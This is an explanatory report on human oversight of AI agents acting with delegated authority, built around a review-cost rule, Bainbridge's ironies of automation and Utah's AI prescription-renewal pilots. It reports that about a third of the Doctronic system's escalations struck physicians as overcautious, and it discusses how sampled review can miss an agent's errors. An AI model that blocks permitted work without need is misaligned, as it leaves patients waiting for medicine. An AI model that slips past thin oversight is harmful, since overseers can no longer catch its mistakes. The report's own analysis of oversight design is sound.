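# Supervising AI agents that act with delegated authority in high-stakes professional work

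## What it means to delegate authority to an AI agent and to supervise it

Delegating authority to an AI agent means letting a software system take actions in a person's or a firm's name without asking about each one first. Supervising it means keeping someone able to check, stop or overrule those actions, and accountable for them. Software that only drafts, scores or recommends, leaving a person to act, has been common in offices, hospitals and control rooms for decades. Agents built on large language models (programs trained on text that can also issue commands to other programs) now act themselves in work such as renewing prescriptions, changing live software and preparing court claims, where mistakes have serious consequences and the law or a client expects a named person to take responsibility for the result.

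Paying a supplier's invoice is an example. Advisory software reads an invoice for $1,250.00, matches it to the purchase order and proposes a payment to a clerk, who looks at it and sends the money. If the company connects the program to its bank account, the program sends the money itself. The model and its error rate may be the same. Suppose the program reads the amount as $12,500.00, a mistake that Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, contrasts with a harmless wrong letter in running text. A clerk responsible for sending the payment might have noticed the extra zero. Without that step, the money has gone and the ledger shows the wrong balance. The agent's next action, perhaps holding back another supplier's payment for lack of cash, starts from that balance.

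People used to check the work as they did the task. When an agent acts for them, someone has to decide whether a separate check is worth the effort and where in the process to put it.

### Agents, authority and supervisors

An agent is an AI system that chooses and takes a series of actions, using tools, to reach a goal someone has set. The tools are other programs it can operate, which here are the bank's payment service and the company's ledger. Delegated authority is the set of actions an agent may take on someone's behalf without asking first. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, treat it as a range from recommendation, through reversible action under approval, to direct changes in the outside world. The authority can also be limited by amount and time. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of an owner who lets an agent trade up to $50,000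 between two set times, after which the permission expires automatically.

Written permissions rarely settle everything an agent will do. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that people instruct agents in vague everyday language, which gives the agents discretion. "Pay what's due this week", for example, leaves the agent to decide what to do about a disputed bill. Authority also tends to grow. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and agents, warns that organisations under pressure to produce delegate more and more. It recommends that they keep a register of what they have delegated and why, and that they make taking a task back routine and free of stigma.

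The supervisor is the person or team who can check, stop or overrule the agent and who answers for its work. Zhu and Cai distinguish whoever grants the authority, whoever operates the controls on that party's behalf, and the people whom the actions affect. In the invoice firm these might be the finance director, the clerk and the supplier. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation to include the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. In licensed work, it is doubtful that responsibility and accountability can be transferred to an agent. Even an agent that holds a bank permission cannot lose a licence or pay damages, so a person must still answer for it.

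### Forms of supervision

Supervisors have several ways of doing their job, and most real arrangements mix them.

- Prior approval: a person must agree before the action takes effect. The agent prepares each payment, and the bank receives it only after the clerk approves.
- Checkpoint: the agent always stops for a person at a fixed step, however confident it is. It stops before the first payment to any new supplier.
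- Escalation: the agent, or a monitor watching it, passes a particular case to a person because something about it is uncertain or unusual. The invoice and the purchase order disagree, so the agent sends both to the clerk.
- Review after the fact: the action takes effect at once and a person checks it later. The clerk goes through yesterday's payments each morning.
- Sampled review: a person checks only some of the finished actions. The clerk draws one payment in twenty at random.
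- Hard limit: something outside the agent enforces a bound that the agent cannot change. The bank rejects any payment above $25,000 from the agent's account.
- Takeover: a person takes control of the work itself. The clerk suspends the agent and settles a disputed account by hand.

Prior approval and review after the fact differ in timing, while checkpoints and escalations differ in what brings a person in. Either a checkpoint or an escalation can lead to prior approval. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, define a checkpoint as occurring at a predetermined step, regardless of the quality of the agent's output. The step is fixed, so an auditor can see in advance where a person will look. An escalation happens only under certain conditions, which suits work where the agent is reliable on most inputs but nobody can list the exceptions beforehand. In Safin and Balta's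 account, the agent decides when to escalate. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) adds a coordinating program that can call a person in when it detects unusual behaviour or mounting cost across several agents.

Escalation works only if something detects the problem. If the agent misreads $1,250 as $12,500 with high confidence, an escalation rule based on confidence lets the payment through. A checkpoint would still stop it, but it would also stop every correct payment of the same kind.

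Safin and Balta describe a public office that replaced a checkpoint with an escalation. An agent there sorted incoming documents, summarised them and emailed each to the responsible unit. In one design, an expert had to confirm every classification before the email went out. As the classifier became more accurate, misdirected items became rare enough that the designers dropped this checkpoint from the working system. Instead, an item went to an expert only when the classifier's confidence fell below a set level. A wrong email also did little harm, since the recipient could notice and forward it. The same change would be harder to defend if the agent were making payments.

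### When review pays

The office's decision follows from a rule that takes one line of algebra. Let p be the chance that the agent's action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes through, c the share of errors that a reviewer catches, R the cost of the review and D the cost of the delay. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is p × L. If a person reviews first, the firm pays R + D and still loses (1 − c) × p × L on the errors that the reviewer misses. Review is the cheaper course when R + D + (1 − c) × p × L is less than p × L, which rearranges to

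p × c × L > R + D.

The left side is the loss that review prevents, and the right side is what review costs. Dividing both sides by c × L gives the error rate at which the two are equal.

In an invented example for the invoice firm, a wrong payment loses $10,000, a reviewer catches 70% of errors, and each review costs $20 in the clerk's time and $15 in delay. The threshold is then $35 ÷ (0.7 × $10,000), or 0.5%. Invoices from a familiar supplier, in the usual format and for the usual amount, might have an error rate of 0.1%, while those with a new layout and changed bank details might have a rate of 2%.

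| Expected cost per payment | Routine invoice, p = 0.1% | Uncertain invoice, p = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts alone | $10 | $200 |
| Person reviews first | $38 | $95 |

The agent should pay the routine invoice alone and wait for the clerk on the uncertain one. Over 1,000 invoices, of which 50 are uncertain, reviewing only the uncertain ones costs $14,250, compared with $19,500 for reviewing none and $40,850 for reviewing all of them. The same policy works in both calm and troubled periods, because p stays below the threshold while conditions are stable and rises above it when something unfamiliar arrives, which makes the agent wait.

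The same inequality applies to review after the fact. D falls to about zero because no action waits for review, but c shrinks to the share of errors that someone both finds and can still undo. If that share is 40%, the threshold is again 0.5%. For the uncertain invoice, though, checking afterwards costs $140 in total, compared with $95 for prior approval, so the firm should still review the invoice before paying it.

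Lonkar derives nearly the same condition for fields that software reads from financial documents, but assumes that a reviewed item has a fixed chance r of being wrong, whatever its error rate was before review. In the symbols above, review is then worth its cost when p > r + (R + D) ÷ L. This version fits a reviewer who sometimes introduces an error into a correct entry. If one reviewed invoice in 200 ends up wrong, the threshold rises from 0.5% to 0.85%. Reviewing invoices with an error rate under 0.5% then does harm even if the review is free.

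Factories faced this choice long before AI. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* explains W. Edwards Deming's all-or-none rule, which holds that under certain conditions it is cheapest to inspect either every incoming part or none. Two of the conditions are that a defective part always makes the finished product fail and that the factory tests the product before it leaves. Where a supplier's quality is erratic, sampling can pay for itself by showing the buyer whether the current batch has enough defects to justify inspecting every part.

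The all-or-none pattern also breaks down when errors spread. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an agent whose unreviewed actions build on one another, so the harm from each rises with the share left unreviewed. Without this effect, the model gives Deming's answer of reviewing everything or nothing. With it, the best policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed when the harm per action is about a third of the review cost, and 8% when the harm is 80% of that cost. The parameters are illustrative rather than drawn from data, but the direction of the effect is believable. A payment that seems too small to justify a check may be worth checking because the agent's next actions will rely on it. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) similarly calculates review costs for whole cases, counting each step every time the agent reaches it, so one frequent step can account for most of the total.

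### What the rule takes for granted

The inequality is only as reliable as its four assumptions: the firm knows p, a reviewer is available, the reviewer actually checks, and someone can measure and repair the loss.

Knowing p takes more evidence than one might expect. If the true error rate is p and cases are independent, the chance of seeing n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. From this, Lonkar shows that a firm needs about 2,995 error-free cases to put the rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The invoice firm's threshold of 0.5% requires 598. The firm can easily collect that many routine invoices, but uncertain ones make up only a twentieth of the flow, so it must process some 12,000 invoices to see 598 of them, and any error among those raises the number required. Invoices from one supplier's template also tend to fail together, and Lonkar warns that counting them as independent overstates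 what the firm knows. The agent's own confidence score can't replace this evidence unless someone has tested the score on the decision in question. High confidence about each printed character, for example, does not mean high confidence that the amount is a debit.

The cost R applies only when a reviewer is available. Lonkar's fuller model caps the share of cases that can go to review, and if no setting meets both the cap and the error limits, the system does not qualify to run alone. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two filters for the same coding agent, one that sends its reviewer five actions a day and one that sends five hundred. The second produces more oversight but a worse outcome, because the reviewer's attention runs out. That result comes from a model, not from observing people, but it fits a nearly self-evident point in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) that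 review capacity does not grow just because agents produce more. D also grows when cases queue. If fifty uncertain invoices arrive in one hour, the last supplier waits much longer than the first.

Firms seldom measure c, which depends on whether the reviewer really checks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that even a careful person can rationally choose to skim when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe approval fatigue, in which users who face one request after another stop attending to what they approve. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should have questioned it, also weakens review and is central to the disputes over health insurance claims. A 99% approval rate is equally consistent with an excellent agent and a reviewer who isn't checking. *Risks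 and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing reviewers directly by planting known errors in the queue and counting how many they catch.

The figure for L leaves out the most. Safin and Balta observe that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action, not on who approved it. Sometimes the action can be changed to make it easier to undo, and they recommend that agents write to a draft or pending record, which becomes official only when someone commits it. Some losses, such as an injury to a patient or a missed court deadline, have no agreed price. Lonkar advises using money only where evidence supports the estimate and ranking losses by severity otherwise. The loss may also fall on someone else. If the invoice firm counts only its own costs, L will barely include the harm to a small supplier who goes unpaid for a month, and the firm will review less than the supplier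 would want. A checkpoint or a hard limit doesn't require a number for L, which is an advantage where nobody can defend one.

The eight cases that follow test these assumptions. The Utah prescription pilot mostly concerns how anyone learns p. The driverless taxi case mostly concerns whether a reviewer is available, and the insurance claims case whether reviewers really check the work. The electronic trading and law firm cases concern losses that happen too fast to stop or come too late to undo.

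### Bainbridge's ironies

The inequality also treats c as fixed, but c depends on how the firm divides the work. Writing about chemical plants and aircraft cockpits, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that a designer who automates whatever can be automated leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are rare and hard, and the operator comes to them out of practice.

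Bainbridge explained that the skill of controlling a process fades without use. An expert who has spent years watching automatic controls may therefore perform like a beginner, making the process swing back and forth around its target instead of moving it there smoothly with few actions. Knowledge fades too, because people easily recall only what they use often. Operators also need a picture of what the plant is currently doing, and in manually run plants they would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form one. Someone who takes over in an emergency does not have that time, and needs more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong.

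Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log does not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Strauch, a former US transport accident investigator, judged the problems still unresolved in a 2017 retrospective, *Ironies of Automation*. The retrospective also describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automatic one.

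It is uncertain how far this carries over to a clerk supervising an invoice agent. The clerk hardly needs manual control skills but does need to know well what a normal invoice from each supplier looks like. Mitchell and colleagues argue that Bainbridge's irony applies in full to AI agents, but theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence concerns people using chatbots and writing aids. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* acknowledges that nearly all the research on oversight predates agents that work for long stretches, and that researchers have rarely tested whether the findings apply to them.

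If it does carry over, the rule can mislead the firm. Suppose the clerk sees only the 50 uncertain invoices in each thousand, loses familiarity with the other 950, and c falls from 0.7 to 0.1. Reviewing an uncertain invoice now prevents $20 of loss and costs $35, so by the inequality the firm should stop reviewing, even though the agent is as likely to be wrong as before. But the inequality only compares review with no review. The firm could also use a better reviewer, set a hard limit, or keep that kind of payment away from the agent.

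Bainbridge recommended that operators keep in practice by running the process by hand for part of each shift, or by training on a simulator if that is impractical. The most reliable systems may need the largest training budgets because they give people the least to do. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, makes preserving people's practical capacities one of five conditions for legitimate delegation. Under the simple rule, practice looks wasteful, since each routine invoice the clerk reviews costs $28 more than it saves, or $1,400 for fifty per thousand. But if that practice kept c at 0.7 when it would otherwise have dropped to 0.2, the firm would save $5,000 on the uncertain invoices. Fifty easy invoices might not have that effect. Bainbridge thought that people prepare for unfamiliar faults by working through simulated rare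 events and learning general strategies, and routine invoices offer little chance to do either.

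## Prescription renewals in Utah: authority widened in stages

In January 2026 Utah announced that an AI system could decide whether to renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. Doctronic, which owns the system, also offers a free medical chatbot and paid video visits with doctors. The Utah Department of Commerce called the pilot the first state-approved programme in the country in which an AI system legally takes part in such decisions (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

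The state and the company agreed to widen the system's authority in steps. Physicians approve every renewal for the first patients, check later renewals after the pharmacy has received them, and eventually check only a sample. The plan lets them measure p, the agent's error rate, while someone can still catch the errors. How much they can learn about p depends on the number of patients at each step and who checks the renewals.

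### One renewal, step by step

Suppose a patient has taken lisinopril for high blood pressure for three years and has run out of refills. Doctronic's proposal describes what happens when she asks for more. The proposal is Schedule B of Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which all parties signed despite the word "draft" in its title.

A patient opens a free account and proves her identity through an outside verification company, then photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug, dose and instructions from the photograph and checks that the name on the label is hers. If it cannot match the names, it rejects the request without a clinician seeing it and gives her an email address for technical support.

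The system then queries Surescripts, a network that holds records of patients' prescriptions. A newer prescription with a different dose would send her case to a clinician licensed in Utah. Otherwise the system interviews her to confirm the drug, the dose and what she takes it for. It also asks whether the drug works, whether she has had side effects, what else she takes, what allergies she has, whether her health has changed and whether she has had the usual laboratory tests. It applies clinical guidelines to her answers and either approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply or escalates the case to a physician. Patients whose cases are escalated get a telehealth appointment, according to the state's results sheet, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026).

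The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI system issued the renewal, and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. The patient's regular doctor may never learn of the renewal. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that Doctronic does not notify that doctor and leaves it to patients to do so, although the refill does appear in Surescripts.

The interview has to supply information missing from the patient's record. In a May 2026 policy memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) acknowledged that Surescripts shows what pharmacies dispensed, whereas a full electronic health record would also include laboratory results, blood pressure readings and notes from recent visits. If this patient's last reading showed that her dose had become too strong, the system would not have that information unless she knew it and mentioned it.

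### What the agreement allows

The Utah legislature created the AI office in 2024 and gave it power to suspend particular rules for companies that want to test AI products. The office's agreement with Doctronic, signed on 23 and 24 October 2025, lasts 12 months and permits one extension of up to 12 more. Either party can end it at any time, for any reason.

Under the agreement, the state's Division of Professional Licensing will not act against Doctronic for "unlawful conduct", which includes practising without a licence, when the company's system authorises a renewal within the agreed terms. The division also waives parts of the telehealth law, so the company need not, for example, produce a medical record for each patient. It will not discipline a clinician for unprofessional conduct if the clinician is only the named prescriber on a renewal and doesn't deal with the patient directly.

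The rest of the law still applies, including privacy law, federal law and a patient's right to sue. The Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that federal law technically does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices, has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

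The delegated authority is narrow. The system may renew only the drugs on an agreed list of about 190, which excludes controlled substances and injections. It may not start a treatment or change a dose, and patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

### The three phases

For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and physicians review every one afterwards. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. Doctronic must also analyse escalated cases every quarter and review the whole system once a year.

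Press accounts describe these phases differently. Becker's Hospital Review, in *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, repeated a Politico report that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, after which the system would handle that class alone. Schedule B instead counts 250 patients across all drugs. The press version would provide much more evidence, because the drug list has at least nine classes and doctors would therefore review at least 2,250 prescriptions. The agreed version spreads 250 patients over about 190 drugs, an average of between one and two patients per drug.

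Fierce Healthcare reported in *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the company would check a 10% sample in phase two, which covers patients 251 to 1,250. Nothing in the signed text supports this. Schedule B requires physicians to review every case in phase two and introduces sampling only in phase three, though the director of the AI office may amend the schedule in writing.

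Schedule B lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no pass mark. In April 2026 the state told the medical licensing board that the company must show consistent safety in phase one before phase two can begin, but the state gave no figure for consistent safety.

### The first five months

The state published results in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When that physician wanted more information first, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one physician thought the information the system had gathered justified renewal. The system escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians considered 69% of those escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

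These percentages have different bases. As shares of all cases they come to the following.

| Outcome | Share of all cases |
|---|---|
| System recommends renewal, first physician agrees | 65.5% |
| System recommends renewal, only the second physician agrees | 4.3% |
| System recommends renewal, neither physician agrees | 2.2% |
| System escalates, physician agrees | 19.3% |
| System escalates, physician thinks it overcautious | 8.7% |

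The first physician reviewing a case therefore agreed with the system 84.8% of the time, and more than half of the disagreements concerned excessive caution. The 2.2% matters most for safety because in those cases two physicians wanted more information before issuing a renewal that the system would have issued. In phase two, the pharmacy would already have received that renewal.

The 97% figure somewhat overstates how often physicians agree with the system. A second physician reviewed a recommendation only when the first had disagreed with it, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Fierce Healthcare attributes the gap between 91% and 97% to normal disagreement between reviewers. The AI office likewise reported in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, that clinicians agree with the system as often as they agree with each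 other. Normal disagreement must explain some of the gap. But if the first physicians' doubts had been pure chance, the second physicians would have shared only about 9% of them, and they shared about a third, so some of those recommendations really were weaker than the rest. To test the office's claim properly, two physicians would need to judge the same randomly chosen cases without seeing the system's answer.

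Doctronic's own physicians reviewed each case using the information the system had collected. If the system failed to ask about a symptom, the reviewer might have no way of knowing about it. A physician who sees the system's recommendation first may also be biased towards it. The same problem arises with health insurance claims.

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but gives no count. Seven months into the partnership, the pilot was still in phase one, so either fewer than 250 patients had used it or the state wanted more evidence before moving on. If the results covered 250 cases, 180 would be recommended renewals, and about five of those would have satisfied neither physician. The underlying rate of such renewals could then plausibly be from 1% to 6%, and a smaller sample would make that range wider.

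The AI office has started an independent review of Doctronic's data. As of early November 2026, no public report gave the review's findings or described a move to phase two.

The office had posted an earlier account, after about three months, on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as carrying no more than minor-to-moderate risk. But a physician had approved every renewal in that period, so the good record reflects the combined performance of the system and its reviewers. (This report later discusses mathematical models of how review can mask an agent's errors.) The office also noted that an outside team had found potential vulnerabilities by deliberately attacking the system, but judged that the safeguards substantially limited the danger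 to ordinary users. It did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

Before the pilot, the main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which Doctronic's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, while a renewal depends on how an existing condition has changed over months, so the match rate is weak evidence of how often the system would renew a drug that a patient should stop taking.

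### What staged review can prove

Even if all 250 patients in phase one go through without a serious error, the system's true rate of serious errors could still be about 1.2%, or one case in 84. This figure comes from setting (1 − p)²⁵⁰ equal to 0.05, as in the calculation for invoices. A system with that error rate would have about a 5% chance of handling 250 cases without a serious error, so the result could not rule out that rate at 95% confidence.

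| Cases in a row without a serious error | Error rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |

If Doctronic later handled 10,000 renewals a month, an error rate of 1.2% would mean 120 serious errors, and a rate of 0.24% would mean 24. Most of what is learned about the error rate therefore comes from the second phase, but physicians then find errors only after the pharmacy has the prescription.

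The figures in the table are also optimistic. The dangerous mistake is a wrong approval, and if the system approves 72% of cases, 250 patients yield only 180 approvals. Finding no errors in those 180 is consistent with a wrong-approval rate as high as about 1.7%, or 2.4% if reviewers notice only 70% of serious errors. The calculation also assumes that cases are independent, but Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost at once for a second or third prescription. Those renewals add less evidence than new patients would, because anything the system got wrong about the patient the first time will probably affect all of them.

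An average over all drugs can hide a problem with one of them. A drug that accounts for one renewal in 500 has a 61% chance of not coming up among 250 patients who each renew one medicine. The system could be reliable for lower-risk drugs such as antihistamines but unreliable for a blood thinner that phase one barely tested. A separate count for each drug class, as the press described it, would have partly addressed this problem.

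In phase three, physicians who review 10% of renewals have a one-in-ten chance of seeing any particular error, and with a 5% sample the chance is one in twenty. If there are k errors and physicians review a random share s of the cases, the chance that they see at least one error is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. For that chance to reach 95%, the system would have to make 29 errors with a 10% sample, or 59 with a 5% sample, assuming reviewers recognise every error they see.

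Reviewing a sample of renewals does little to protect individual patients, but with enough renewals it can show that the error rate has changed. If one renewal in 1,000 is seriously wrong and reviewers check 10% of 10,000 renewals a month, they see 1,000 cases and have a 63% chance each month of finding at least one serious error. At 1,000 renewals a month, they see 100 cases and the chance falls to about 10%. A small service with a fixed sampling percentage could run for most of a year before anyone noticed such a problem.

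Monthly review also limits what a physician can correct. A patient who received a 90-day supply of the wrong medicine might have taken it for four weeks before a reviewer opened the case. Stopping the medicine then would prevent some of the harm, but only if the reviewer's sample included that patient.

It would help to sample more heavily where errors would do the most damage. If blood thinners made up about 8% of renewals, a physician could check every blood thinner renewal and one in fifty allergy tablet renewals with about the same effort as checking 10% of all renewals. Schedule B specifies only a percentage of all renewals.

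Learning p in stages is also difficult because the system changes. Schedule B provides for regular updates and for feeding clinical outcomes back into training, yet patients pass through the three phases once. If a new version behaves differently, the 250 or 1,250 earlier cases come from a system that no longer exists, and the state would have reason to return the new version to an earlier phase.

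### Escalations that physicians thought unnecessary

Physicians considered almost a third of the escalations overcautious. According to the results sheet that Marginal Revolution quotes, the state thinks overcaution is appropriate for a new system and would like less of it in the long term, but is in no hurry. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more.

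If tuning removed exactly the unnecessary escalations, approvals would rise from 72% of cases to 80.7%, and escalations would fall from 28% to 19.3%. But the system can't tell in advance which escalations a physician will consider unnecessary, so a lower bar for approval would also let through some cases that physicians now want to see. The agreement rates from phase one would not apply to the tuned system.

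The share of unnecessary escalations alone is not enough to conclude that the system escalates too often. Under the inequality in the previous section, escalation is worthwhile when p × c × L exceeds the cost of the review and the delay. Suppose a harmful renewal costs $2,000 on average, a physician prevents 70% of such renewals, and a visit plus the wait costs $60. Escalation is then worthwhile when the chance of a harmful renewal is above 4.3%. Physicians thought 69% of the escalations were appropriate. Even if only one in ten of those would have led to harm, the average chance across all escalations would be 6.9%, still above that threshold. Borderline cases carry less risk than the average, and whether the system should escalate fewer of them depends on how much less, which can't be determined from the published figures.

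Slow renewals also harm patients who run out of medicine while they wait. The AI office cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicine is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, but his figure includes people who cannot afford their medicine, whom faster renewal won't help much. The pilot should measure how many patients go without medicine because a renewal is slow, but the state has scheduled most such measures for later phases.

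### The licensing board's objections and the state's reply

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, called for the immediate suspension of the pilot. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. Its members argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because someone has to adjust the dose, look for side effects and interactions, and confirm that the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without these checks might stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board also suspected that enthusiasm for AI and financial motives had overridden safety.

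The state refused a day later. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state had no financial interest in the result. Its main argument was that the pilot already operates at the standard of care as long as a physician reviews every renewal, as in phase one. It also cited the ban on new prescriptions and changed doses and the requirement that patients see a physician at regular intervals. It invited the board to review the data and help assess future proposals.

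The reply answers the demand for suspension better than it answers the objection. Having a physician approve each renewal removes most of the immediate danger, but phase one is meant to lead to phases two and three, where the board's worry applies in full. For those phases the state offered monthly reports, random sampling and its power to cancel. In April there was not yet evidence to show whether these would be enough. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wrote to the board and urged it to press for strong safeguards to preserve physicians' oversight.

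The AI office gave a fuller argument in its May memo, after critics complained that the system lacks access to patients' health records. It compared the system with ordinary practice, which is often less careful than the board's description suggests. Doctors covering for colleagues work through queues of refill requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists may dispense an emergency supply without the prescriber's authorisation, and telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met. Requiring Doctronic to have full records would hold it to a standard that these channels do not meet. But the office conceded that the comparison is incomplete. A pharmacist may know the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. Missing records also matter most in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic's system handles.

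The office considered requiring either access to the patient's record or a free telehealth visit before any renewal. It decided against this partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and might lose access. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one or the other, and that Doctronic record why patients decline. It reasoned that the drug list already excludes medicines for which recent test results matter most. That reasoning seems inconsistent with the rest of the memo, where the office proposed test requirements for two drugs on the list. Patients on apixaban, a blood thinner, would need current laboratory results on file, and patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

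Those proposals do address some of the board's concerns, drug by drug. Before each renewal of a blood thinner, the system would ask about signs of bleeding, certain painkillers and planned operations, and it would escalate if any answer was positive. As a checkpoint, a physician would also have to see the patient at about day 90, whatever the answers. The office proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. Its later slides for the board list changes to the pilot, including one removed drug, clearer procedures for certain others and outside validation of the data. By November, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) put the number of dropped drugs at two, and the state had reduced the system's authority before widening it.

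### The pilots of October 2026

On 5 October 2026 the AI office announced three more pilots. Much like Doctronic, August AI will renew existing prescriptions. Its first list has about 148 drugs, according to FOX 13, and sorts them by risk. Expect Fitness will use AI to assign diagnosis codes from a questionnaire and draft home exercise plans for women with pelvic floor disorders, which physical therapists will review in the first stage. Unlike Doctronic's system, Nolla Health's writes first prescriptions. It scores acne from photographs of the patient's face and chooses among eight creams and gels.

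The office changed several things after its experience with Doctronic. Its director, Zach Boyd, told KPCW that the pilot with August AI adds outside evaluators, better links to health records, clearer accountability for the company and a method for deciding which drugs are too risky (*Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*). HealthDay reports that August AI and Expect Fitness need written approval from the state before they reduce human oversight. Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and the board will choose a physician to oversee the reviews. Nolla must report adverse events within 24 hours, according to Cybernews (*AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*).

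Nolla's agreement also sets pass marks, which Doctronic's lacks. *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, summarises two conditions for moving up a stage. Reviewing physicians must agree with at least 95% of the system's prescriptions, and the system must not miss any "hard stop", meaning a case where the patient doesn't qualify for the drug and a physician should take over at once. Grounds for exclusion include pregnancy and a weakened immune system. The second condition is stricter than a ban on serious adverse events, because a missed hard stop counts even if the patient comes to no harm. Once both conditions are met, the AI office must still approve the move.

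| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Renew about 190 existing drugs | Write first and repeat prescriptions for eight acne medicines |
| Physician approves first | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews all cases afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Physician reviews a sample | 5–10% monthly | At least 10% monthly |
| Pass mark in the agreement | No figure | 95% agreement, no missed hard stops |
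| Error rate still possible after two clean stages | 0.24% | 0.6% |

Nolla's stages are much shorter than Doctronic's, although its system makes a bigger decision. The lower stakes partly justify the shorter stages. Nolla's chief executive told the Los Angeles Times that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and a patient who develops them can stop using the cream. When L is that small, a firm can accept a higher error rate, and 500 patients may be enough to show that the rate is acceptable, though they would not be enough for apixaban.

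With only 100 patients, a system can meet the 95% condition even if its long-run rate of agreement with physicians is lower. A system with a long-run rate of 90% has about a 6% chance of scoring 95 or better, and one with a rate of 93% has a 29% chance. A system with a long-run rate above 95% can also fail. Nolla claims agreement above 96% in internal tests, as NDTV Profit reported in *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. A system with a long-run rate of 96% would fall short about one time in five.

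Two physicians review each prescription in Nolla's first stage, so the result also depends on how the company counts cases where they disagree. Doctronic's recommendations would have failed a 95% agreement test if only the first physician's opinion counted, but passed if agreement from either physician was enough.

A useful test of the hard stops depends on having enough patients who should trigger one. If ten of the first 100 patients have a disqualifying condition and the system catches all ten, it could still miss up to 26% of such patients, at 95% confidence. The company could test this more easily with invented patients before launch. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL for *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tried the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, but he did not say how many should have triggered a stop.

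### Liability and the gradual widening of scope

Utah has promised not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). This raises the question of who is responsible for a bad renewal. Stakeholders have asked the AI office to examine liability and professional conduct standards, according to the State of Utah's slides. The slides also list Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, as a member of the state's advisory group for AI in healthcare.

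The agreement leaves patients free to sue, and Becker's reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its system to the same standard as a physician. But Doctronic's terms of service once stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that a doctor–patient relationship existed, and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The AI office found these terms inconsistent with a service that issues prescriptions. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the cap, and later listed changes to the terms among the improvements to the pilot.

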